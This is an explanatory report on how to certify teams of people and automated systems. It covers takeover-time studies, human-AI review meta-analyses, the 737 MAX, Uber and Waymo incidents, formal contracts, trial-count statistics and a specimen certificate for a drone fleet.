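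The UN rule for level 3 cars normally allows at least ten seconds, well above the mean of 2.7 seconds, but a certifier has to worry about the slowest drivers, whose times can't be seen in an average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator, under no time pressure, took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Some of the slow ones were probably just taking their time, so the range overstates the danger in an emergency. However, participants in an experiment know that something is likely to happen, so a commuter who has made hundreds of uneventful trips could be slower to respond.

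In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A driver who responds in three seconds may meet the rule and still handle a sharp bend badly.

### When people review the work of an AI

Reviewing differs from taking over because the reviewer can usually take her time. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that each measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

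Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. Participants used the same interface and had help from an AI that was 73% accurate.

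| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who can barely spot fake reviews also cannot judge whether the AI's recommendation is good. On 100 hotel reviews, they would have overruled the AI when it was right four more times than they corrected it when it was wrong.

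This is a problem for certification, because regulators tend to add a human reviewer once a machine is good enough to do the job. However, the experiments measured average accuracy, and a reviewer who lowers it slightly might still be worth having if she catches the few errors that would kill someone. Also, in more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

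Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Again, human-AI combinations beat people alone (0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

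AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The results agree with those of the earlier review, which used almost entirely different studies, so a large error is less likely.

Neither analysis shows directly whether reviewers notice when a current AI system is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and planting errors in half of the recommendations may have made the doctors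 more watchful than they would be at work.

### How to calculate the credit for a person

A safety case gives a person credit when it counts on her to catch some of the machine's faults. The simplest calculation is a multiplication, which rearranges the formula from the delivery-van example:

rate of unhandled faults = rate of machine faults × share that the person misses

Suppose a machine has one dangerous fault every 1,000 hours. If its supervisor misses one in ten of these faults, the team has one unhandled fault every 10,000 hours, but if she misses half of them, the team has one every 2,000 hours.

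| Machine fault every | Share missed | Unhandled fault every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 2,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 20,000 hours |

The last two rows show Bainbridge's irony. A company that makes its machine ten times more reliable may keep the old miss rate in its safety case and claim one unhandled fault every 100,000 hours. If the supervisor has become worse at catching faults and now misses half of them, the true figure is one every 20,000 hours.

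The team is still twice as safe as before. Even if she missed every fault, the team would only return to its original rate of one missed fault every 10,000 hours. The irony therefore implies that the certificate may overstate the team's safety fivefold, not that reliable machines are more dangerous.

Sometimes certification should give no credit for a pilot's ability to handle a fault. Neogi and colleagues say that relying on the pilot may not be viable if she has too little time to respond, cannot keep track of the situation well enough, or has let her skills fade too far. A fault in the software that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor air taxi could leave even an alert pilot with nothing useful to do.

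The multiplication also assumes that the chance of missing a fault is the same whatever caused it. Suppose fog causes half of a machine's faults, and the supervisor misses 80% of faults in fog but only 10% in clear weather. Overall she misses 45%, which gives one unhandled fault about every 2,200 hours. A company that tested her only in clear weather would claim one every 10,000 hours.

The multiplication fails more severely when faults are simultaneous. If ten machines each fail once every 1,000 hours and the faults come one at a time, the supervisor faces ten faults in 1,000 hours and misses one. If a faulty map reaches every machine and causes all ten faults in the same minute, and she can deal with only two machines before the others do harm, she misses eight. Eight times as many faults go unhandled, although the average fault rate and the supervisor's skill haven't changed. The San Francisco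 power cut followed this pattern, although the main harm there was delay.

### The 737 MAX: pilots would recognise the fault

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two airliners, which crashed and killed 346 people.

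In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on the pilots to handle such an event. It assumed that they would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which they already had a procedure, and respond within about four seconds. US guidance allowed this assumption. But a congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, with a result he considered catastrophic.

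Boeing had also tested pilots' reactions to the movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, that failure triggered the stall warning, which shook the control column, and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots had to find the cause while facing several alarming symptoms. The same fault both set off the software and made the pilots less likely to diagnose the problem, as fog does in the example above.

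The credit had some basis. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that was moving the stabiliser and landed safely. But they had an extra pilot in the cockpit, travelling as a passenger, and a safety case for a crew of two cannot assume one will be there.

Neogi and colleagues report that after the accidents, airworthiness authorities asked committees of the standards body SAE International to address such assumptions. By 2025, a subcommittee had started drafting guidance. Aircraft makers study pilots' reactions in simulators, but the industry had no agreed document on how to validate a claim about what a crew will do, or on what evidence would justify it.

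### Uber: a safety driver would keep watching

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the federal crash investigation, the driver had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact.

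The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the braking system that Volvo had built into the car. In both decisions, Uber assumed that the driver would be watching the road. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

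Uber assumed that a person with almost nothing to do would stay attentive for hours. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so the failure was one of attention rather than skill. They blamed the driver's distraction and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, removing the only person who could have noticed that the driver wasn't watching.

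### Waymo: a remote adviser would be right

The third case had no victims. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

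The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Waymo's design assumed that the person would answer correctly, or at least that the car would reject a dangerous answer, as all seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry said their cars would. Both assumptions failed here. The car acted correctly at first, but a person's wrong answer led it to change its behavior.

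The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said no. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether the picture was outdated because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. A lag of a fraction of a second also seems an unlikely cause, since the bus was standing still.

Earlier incidents that looked the same had a different cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explained that a software release had made some cars move off because they calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025.

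The update evidently did not end the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate in November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The regulator will need to identify which incidents began when a person gave a wrong answer, because better driving software alone may not prevent those.

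In CBS News's *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. NTSB's account gives this some support, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a comparison with careless drivers doesn't show whether the remote assistant made this car safer.

### Can better design restore the credit?

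A common reply is to improve the alerts and displays, and the takeover studies support alerts that people can hear or feel. But an alert regains a person's attention only if the machine detects its own problem in time, which Uber's did not. The 737 MAX pilots had more warnings than they could interpret.

The evidence on displays that explain an AI's reasoning is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. They call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways too.

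Practice addresses skill more directly. US regulators made simulator training a condition for pilots' return to the 737 MAX, and doctors could do some colonoscopies without AI to maintain their skills. Practice works best for faults that someone has foreseen. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents that pilots had contained. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

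Practice also does little to keep a supervisor attentive on a quiet night. Airlines rely partly on procedures that require pilots to check each other and the instruments, because skipping a check usually has no consequences. Such rules need a second person to enforce them, and a supervisor working alone has nobody to notice her lapses.

A more promising idea is to switch the task between the person and the machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. People in a flight simulator steered, managed fuel and watched an automated engine monitor that sometimes failed. At first, they detected few of the failures. Some then had to monitor the engine by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had not monitored the engine by hand.

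Ten minutes of manual control brought a large benefit, at least within an experiment of an hour and a half. A certifier would want to know how long the effect lasts over months of work. Manual control also adds risk, because the person makes errors that the machine would not have made, and each handover could cause the kind of confusion that stopped the go-around. A company could limit the danger by scheduling the manual periods when mistakes are easy to correct, such as during cruise in clear weather.

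The most radical response is to stop relying on a person to catch the machine's faults in the moment. This is possible if the machine can reach a minimal risk condition unaided, such as by pulling over and stopping. If the machine with a fault every 1,000 hours reached a safe state after 99 faults out of 100, it would have one unhandled fault every 100,000 hours unsupervised, a tenth of the rate with the supervisor who misses one in ten.

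The machine still has to detect the problem, and a fault that disables its sensors may also prevent it from finding a safe place to stop. Similarly, Markey's office says the robotaxi companies' assurance assumes that a car can pull off the road without guidance from the staff it has just lost contact with. Whether stopping is safe also depends on where the vehicle is. A car that stops on a level crossing has not reached a minimal risk condition, and an aircraft can't stop until it has landed.

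Simple, separately tested software can protect against some specific hazards in such cases. Hobbs and Li call this run-time assurance. A small program that engineers fully understand monitors a complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, and changes any output that would break a safety limit. The F-16 system that pulls pilots out of dives works this way and uses no machine learning. The method depends on a limit that engineers can define exactly, such as distance from the ground. A rule such as "do not pass a school bus that is loading children" is much harder to define.

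The Waymo car could have used a cruder version. It had already stopped, as a car beside a loading school bus should. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car that has stopped for a suspected school bus moves again, or have the car wait until its sensors detect the stop arms folding. Either rule would delay the car needlessly when the bus was an ordinary one, and a car that waits too long may block an ambulance.

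After the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing retrained pilots and also changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than a pilot could pull back. The MCAS changes probably produced most of the improvement, because pilots would need to intervene less often and could do so more easily.

### Should the rules require a person anyway?

The multiplication leaves out the harm a supervisor causes by overriding good decisions. Suppose she takes over unnecessarily and causes a dangerous situation once every 5,000 hours. In 10,000 hours with the original machine, she would miss one fault and cause two dangerous situations, a total of three. The machine alone would have had ten faults, so she is well worth having.

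The improved machine has one fault every 10,000 hours, and she misses half of them. Over 10,000 hours, the team would average half a missed fault and two dangerous interventions, or 2.5 in total, compared with one fault for the machine alone. Requiring her presence would therefore make the team 2.5 times as dangerous as the machine. These rates are invented, but the hotel-review experiment and the school bus case had the same pattern.

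Ben Green (2022) makes a broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask. He argues that the requirement also makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because the human reviewer seems to be a safeguard. Green wants agencies to first show that their proposed oversight works, which is close to asking an applicant to prove its miss rate.

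Those who favor keeping a person in the system, such as Neogi and colleagues, argue that designers can never foresee every hazard and that people are currently the main source of recovery from the hazards designers miss. The incidents that pilots contained without a procedure support this. However, that sample includes only successes, so it shows that pilots can improvise a rescue but not how often they fail to. A fair calculation would estimate separately how much a person helps when a fault was foreseen, when it was unforeseen, and when there is no fault.

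Another argument for keeping a human overseer is accountability. Even if the overseer never improves a decision, somebody should answer for it, and victims and courts cannot question software. Shipping regulators take this view in insisting on a human master for every autonomous ship, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act also assumes that a person oversees the system.

In the Uber case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was plainly at fault, but the company had chosen to delay the braking and to leave her alone in the car. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

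Neogi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between authority and responsibility. When a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome, she has to monitor the machine, which adds to her workload. If she lacks the time or information to monitor it properly, making her responsible does not improve safety.

Regulators could meet most of the demand for accountability without assuming that the accountable person can reliably step in when the machine fails. A van company could name the engineer who decides where and in what weather its vans may drive, and hold her responsible for those decisions, which she has time to think through. Its safety case would assume that she catches no faults on the road. If the vans could not meet the permitted error rate under that assumption, the company would have to improve them, restrict where they drive, or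 put someone in each van and measure how many faults that person catches.

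## How could a whole team be tested and certified?

A safety case that relies on a supervisor needs the supervisor's measured miss rate, but that rate covers only one team member doing one job. A certifier also needs to know whether the members' duties fit together, what the machine may do without approval, and how well the people and the machine perform as a team. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to find out, based on proofs, enforced limits, supervised experience and statistics.

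### Proving that the duties fit together

In their NASA-backed project on an AI co-pilot, Bhattacharyya and colleagues treated the pilot as part of the system, with requirements of her own. They started from two scenarios and worked out the roles of the pilot and the software in each. In one, tall buildings disturb the aircraft's GPS, so the GPS position no longer matches those from a laser scanner and a motion sensor. The software warns the pilot that the GPS seems unreliable and recommends another sensor, and she agrees or disagrees. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing, and the software proposes other places to land.

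Next, they modelled the team's architecture: its members, the messages between them and a contract for each member. A contract states what a member will do, given what it may assume about the others. Under these contracts, the software must keep using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable one is available. The pilot must answer every alert.

They then proved nine properties of the team from these contracts. For each one, the proof software looks for a sequence of events that obeys every contract but breaks the property. If no such sequence exists, the property holds. One of the nine is that the team navigates by an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the software, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

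The proof therefore doesn't rule out the team navigating by a bad sensor, but it narrows the possible causes to three, one of which is pilot error. A certifier would still have to measure how often pilots wrongly reject the alert.

The last step was to verify that the co-pilot software satisfies its part of the contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues translated its rules for a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the abandoned landing, and tried both scenarios in a flight simulator.

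The whole process exposed nine errors. Five were in the software's design, including one that let it recommend a sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. Two came from the translation and one from the software's requirements. The ninth was in the pilot's requirements, which had her choosing a new landing site one time step too late. A review of the software alone would probably have missed this error.

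Mistakes in the model can also make a proof worthless. A wrongly declared variable once caused the checker to accept false properties. The model also counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is close to another sensor's. Two sensors with the same error would therefore pass, and the software would tell the pilot to distrust the only correct one.

The main limit is the assumption that the pilot does what her contract requires. Designers can enforce part of the contract through the display, for example by greying out the button for abandoning a landing when the aircraft isn't landing, but they can't make her answer an alert. The 2021 study left late and missing answers to future work. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the finished project also analysed faults such as a delayed response.

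This addition matters in the go-around example. Under a contract in which the pilot confirms every go-around immediately, the tools could prove that the aircraft always climbs. Allowing for late confirmation would expose the case in which neither she nor the software starts the climb.

A model can also leave out the dangerous scenario. Neogi and colleagues describe an Iowa State University project that identified this as a key gap in model-based safety analysis. They also describe an MIT method that searches for unsafe combinations of actions by several team members, including gaps and overlaps in authority. At the start of the climb, for example, the pilot and the software might both act, only one might act, or neither might. An analyst who listed these combinations would have to ask what happens if neither acts, even if no earlier accident had suggested that case.

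The project later added a learning function, which adjusts how early the software warns about a sensor to suit the pilot. Davis reports that the team proved every requirement again for the new version. According to *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), an alert should become more likely in future if the pilot accepts it. This seems risky if the reverse also holds, because a pilot who wrongly dismisses alerts would train the software to stop giving them. The training runs that Neogi and colleagues describe used scripted answers, so they don't show how the software would adapt to real pilots.

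### Limiting what each member may do alone

Another approach lets a machine make unpredictable decisions but restricts the actions that may follow. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie arranges the team in five levels, from top to bottom: the human team leader, her interface, a manager that distributes tasks, managers for the individual tasks, and the resources that carry them out, such as robots.

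Every member below the leader follows the same routine. When it receives a task, it checks that the task is within its authorised power (the actions it may take without asking its superior) and draws up several plans. It predicts the consequences of each plan, ranks the plans, and checks whether it may carry out the best one. If not, it checks the next. If none is permitted, it switches to a fail-safe plan and informs its superior, which may pass the problem further up, as far as the leader.

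For example, a delivery drone's landing pad might be blocked. Its first choice is to land in the car park next door, but that isn't a listed landing site. Its second is to wait overhead, but that would use battery power it must keep in reserve. Its third is to return to the depot, which is allowed. The parcel arrives late, but the drone has stayed within its limits.

Gillespie would allow machine learning in every part of this routine except the part that authorises the action. That part must always give the same answer to the same plan. A tester then doesn't need to understand how the drone ranks its plans to show that it never chooses an unlisted landing site. An investigator can also trace each action to the leader or to the organisation that designed or maintained the machine.

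The result depends on who sets the limits and how well. Gillespie holds whoever specifies which decisions must go up a level responsible for safety, and wants the limits to keep actions "reasonable", which is a legal and social term rather than an engineering one. In one example, a care robot offers an elderly person her medicine again five minutes after she refuses it, and alerts a medical professional after several refusals. An engineer can program the robot to send the alert after, say, three refusals, but whether three is reasonable depends on the medicine.

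Stricter limits also mean more work for the leader. If each of six drones makes 100 decisions an hour and refers 2% of them to her, she gets one every five minutes. If a certifier tightened the limits so that the drones referred 20%, she would get one every 30 seconds. In Gillespie's design, the interface monitors her workload and suggests ways to reduce it, but she still has to choose among the suggestions when she is busiest.

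Permitted actions can also conflict. If all six drones are allowed to return to the depot, they could all arrive at once. Members at the same level compare their plans and refer conflicts they can't resolve. A tester would therefore need to create such conflicts as well as check each drone's limits. Gillespie works through several examples on paper but does not report tests of a team built this way.

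### Qualifying a team in stages

Limits work best for situations that someone can list in advance. In other situations, armed forces rely on the pilot's judgement, but only after she has qualified.

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) compares how the US Navy approves aircraft and pilots. Engineers clear an aircraft by assessing its risks, assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it. Qualifying the pilot depends largely on trust. Someone who wants to command a helicopter first serves as second pilot, then completes a syllabus, meets a set of requirements and faces an oral board. The commanding officer who then qualifies her trusts the decisions she will make when something goes wrong.

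Costello looked for an equivalent for machines. He broke a pilot's task down into basic requirements, specified the conditions in which a machine could make the decisions itself, and analysed the specification with formal methods. He then examined flight tests of an autonomous helicopter system that had to land in confined areas. The system succeeded under controlled conditions but could not complete the task in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used her judgement.

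A regulator could adapt the naval stages to a human-machine team by qualifying the pilot and the co-pilot software together. The pair might start in a simulator, then fly cargo with a second human pilot aboard, and then carry passengers in good weather. The regulator would widen the operating envelope only after the pair had done well at each stage. Instead of holding an oral board, an examiner could describe an unfamiliar failure, ask the pilot what the software will do, and then run the failure in the simulator. This test would have exposed the misunderstanding in the go-around.

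The failed landings show the weakness of this approach. An examiner who has seen a pilot handle 20 emergencies well can reasonably expect her to handle the next one, because people apply common sense to new problems. A machine that has handled 20 may have learned nothing that helps with a different kind of emergency. Its record is therefore good evidence only for conditions like those it has already handled.

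The early stages can also make the pair look safer than it is. The second human pilot on the cargo flights might catch mistakes that would go unnoticed after she left, so the regulator would have to count her interventions as failures of the pair.

A commander's trust is also hard for an outsider to audit. Costello addressed part of this problem by simulating 729 combinations of sensor errors to show how a tester could measure whether a machine with deteriorating sensors still has enough information to make sound decisions. A regulator would need similar measures for the commander, such as how often she correctly predicts what the software will do.

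### Testing a machine together with its review rule

Statistics can replace some of the examiner's judgement. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the company Scale AI's method for qualifying an AI agent together with the rule that decides when a person reviews its work. They tried it on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It then gives a verdict and a confidence level.

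The review rule sends a case to a clinician if the agent's confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold means more review and usually fewer errors. The reliability of the combination is:

team reliability = share accepted × agent's accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues first ran each agent on all the cases and recorded its verdicts and confidence. Using half of the cases, they looked for the rule that required the least review while meeting the reliability target with a margin of five percentage points. They then applied that rule, unchanged, to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the evidence showed with 95% confidence that it met the target, so an estimate just above the target was not enough.

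The target was 76%, and 15 of the 16 systems reached it. Four of them show how much the results differed.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated team reliability | Lower limit at 95% confidence | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
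| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None (did not qualify) |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. In 1,000 audits, clinicians would review 392 of GPT-5.4's cases and 296 of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong, so the rule could send fewer correct verdicts to clinicians. A certifier who compared only the agents' accuracy would have expected both to need about the same number of clinicians.

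For these results, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of human reviews would end in a correct result, rather than measuring how well clinicians handled the referred cases. They therefore did not test whether the referred cases are harder than average, whether the agent's verdict sways clinicians, or whether clinicians become less accurate after a hundred cases in a day. They also did not account for how long each review takes.

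The last column of the table limits this problem by giving the certifier a minimum clinician accuracy to check. GPT-5.6-Luna would lose its qualification if clinicians were right 88% of the time instead of 90%, while Sonnet 5 would keep it even at 70%. A hospital could have its own clinicians review a sample of referred cases and compare their accuracy with this minimum.

A combination can also qualify under this method when the machine adds nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five different confidence levels, so the only rule that met the target with the margin was to send every case to a clinician. That combination qualified only because the clinician was assumed to be right 90% of the time.

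### How many trials are enough?

A target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. Teams that fly aircraft or drones need far lower failure rates, which 375 cases are too few to establish. Even if none of them had failed, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.8%.

This figure comes from a simple calculation. If a team fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a team failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

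(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a team's failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the team fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. A company that kept extending the test until its team passed would have more than a 5% chance of passing with an unsafe team.

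A team that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. An applicant that wants to pass the first time therefore needs a much safer team than the certificate requires, or a much longer test.

The trials must also be independent. If a company flies the same route 3,000 times in one calm week, it learns little about how the team performs in storms. If one supervisor takes part in all 3,000 trials, they provide evidence about her but not about her colleagues. Similarly, Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one audit as new cases.

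These trials are slow because people take part in them. If each trial simulates a ten-minute emergency, 3,000 trials take 500 hours. If the company wants to fly four, five or six drones, by day or by night, there are six team configurations, and testing each separately takes 18,000 trials and 3,000 hours.

Even that many trials is slightly too few if the certifier wants to be 95% confident about all six configurations at once. If every configuration had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the limit, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 26%. Reducing this to 5% would take about 4,800 trials for each configuration, or nearly 29,000 in all.

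### When can evidence carry over?

If the company split 3,000 trials evenly among the six configurations and saw no failures, the average failure rate across the six would probably be below 0.1%. But the 500 trials of any single configuration would support only a rate below 0.6%. If one configuration failed once in 300 trials on average and the other five never failed, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no failures in all 3,000 trials.

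Joint states multiply as a team adds machines, so nobody can test every combination. The company therefore needs a reason to believe that evidence from one configuration applies to another, and the contracts in a formal model can provide one. If the company replaces a drone's camera and the new one meets the old camera's contract, the proof about the team still holds and only the camera needs verification. This works as long as the contract covers everything the other members depend on. If the new camera sends a blurrier picture to the supervisor and the contract doesn't mention picture quality, the proof won't show that she now misses obstacles.

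An enforced limit can also allow test results for a particular hazard to carry over to a larger team. If separate, simple software keeps each drone in its own corridor, and a tester has shown that the drones cannot leave their corridors, collision tests with four drones may carry over to six. But the limit does not help the supervisor, who has two more drones to watch.

The company could also test the hardest configuration and argue that the others are easier. For example, it might run all 3,000 trials with six drones at night. The OFFSET exercise showed that a larger fleet is not always harder to supervise, so the company would need some evidence that the other configurations are easier. It could run 300 trials of each of the other five and compare the waiting times and the share of faults that supervisors missed. If these were no worse than with six drones at night, the argument would be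 much stronger.

That plan takes 4,500 trials instead of 18,000. On their own, 300 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, so most of the case for the five easier configurations would depend on the argument. A certifier should accept the plan only if the company chose the hardest configuration before it saw any results.

Evidence about people carries over least well, because supervisors may differ greatly from one another, while drones of the same model with the same software should behave alike. If the company opens a second control room with newly hired staff, it can reuse its flight test results but has to measure how many faults the new supervisors miss.

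### A specimen certificate for six drones

Suppose the company uses its drones to carry blood samples from four clinics to a hospital laboratory. It decides to fly only by day, and tests the full fleet of six. Its certificate might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Item | What the certificate allows or requires | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Samples of up to 2 kg, on mapped routes, by day, in winds below 36 km/h | Operations director |
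| Machine types | Up to six drones of one model, all with software version 4.2 | Manufacturer for the design, maintenance manager for the version installed |
| Supervision ratio | One supervisor for up to six drones in the air, with a second who can join within two minutes | Operations director |
| Autonomy in steering and avoiding obstacles | The drone acts alone, and the supervisor can override it | Manufacturer |
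| Autonomy in diverting to a listed landing site | The drone acts, then informs the supervisor | Manufacturer |
| Autonomy in landing anywhere else | The drone proposes a site, and waits for the supervisor's approval | Supervisor on duty |
| Staff training | A simulator test with planted faults before starting work and every three months | Training manager |
| Communication delay | At most half a second each way | Communications manager |
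| Fallback | After 110 seconds without an answer, or ten seconds without a radio link, the drone flies to a listed site reserved for it | Manufacturer for the manoeuvre, operations director for keeping the sites clear |
| Monitoring | A record of every request, wait, override and missed fault, with a monthly report to the certifier | Safety manager |

This certificate gives the degree of autonomy separately for each function. It has no overall level, unlike the autonomy certificates that researchers have proposed for AI agents. Together, the rows define the team's operating envelope.

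The items depend on each other. In tests, supervisors took 20 seconds to decide whether a drone could land at an unlisted site. If all six drones send requests at once, the last waits 100 seconds, which is just within the 110 seconds the batteries allow. Each drone has its own reserved site because a storm or a radio failure could send all six to their fallback at the same time.

Different items also call for different evidence. A tester can check the software that authorises landings to show that the drones never land at an unlisted site without approval. The supervision ratio needs trials with real supervisors, who get credit in the certificate only for the faults they caught in those trials. To show that the duties fit together, the company could model what happens when a supervisor answers just as a drone gives up waiting. The supervisor might then believe they had chosen the landing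 site while the drone acted on its own choice.

The right-hand column applies Gillespie's rule that someone identifiable must answer for every decision. Each person also needs the power to meet the condition. A communications manager can't fairly answer for delays if the operations director refuses to pay for a second network. Likewise, the supervisor answers for the landings she approves but not for the number of drones she must watch, because the director sets that number.

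The monitoring records should include the reasons for a drone's decisions. Fisher and colleagues point out that a certifier may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. In their example, a car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in its memory or to avoid an accident. Similarly, a drone that diverts because of a faulty wind sensor needs repair, while one that diverts because of strong wind is working properly.

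### Which changes should trigger retesting?

A certificate should state in advance which changes cancel it or require new tests. Otherwise the company will judge whether a change is minor, and it will usually have a financial reason to decide that it is.

| Change | What to test again | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A seventh drone | Simultaneous requests, waiting times and missed faults with seven drones, and the new fallback site | Flight tests of a single drone |
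| A second model of drone | The new model alone, with the old model and with supervisors, including lost radio links | Tests of the old model alone |
| A software update | The changed part, and the whole team if the drones now act, ask or display information differently | Verification of the unchanged parts, if their contracts still hold |
| Fewer staff | A diversion of the whole fleet, and handovers between supervisors, with the smaller team | Tests of the drones and their software |

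Adding the seventh drone invalidates the certificate, though it looks like the smallest of these changes. If all seven drones request help at once, the last waits 120 seconds, ten seconds longer than its battery allows. The operations director could keep the second supervisor in the control room all day, or the manufacturer could fit larger batteries. Either might solve the problem, but the company would have to test the new arrangement before using it.

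Adding a second model affects nearly every item. Supervisors have to learn when it signals for help and how it behaves when it fails. The manufacturer is accountable for how the new model works alone, but the operations director chose to combine the two, so she should be accountable for the tests of the mixed fleet.

Software updates are the hardest to classify. An update might make the drones better at recognising safe landing sites, so they propose unlisted sites twice as often. Every contract still holds and each proposal may be better, but the supervisor has twice as many requests to answer. The manufacturer should have to state what an update changes, and the safety manager should compare how many requests a few drones make before and after it.

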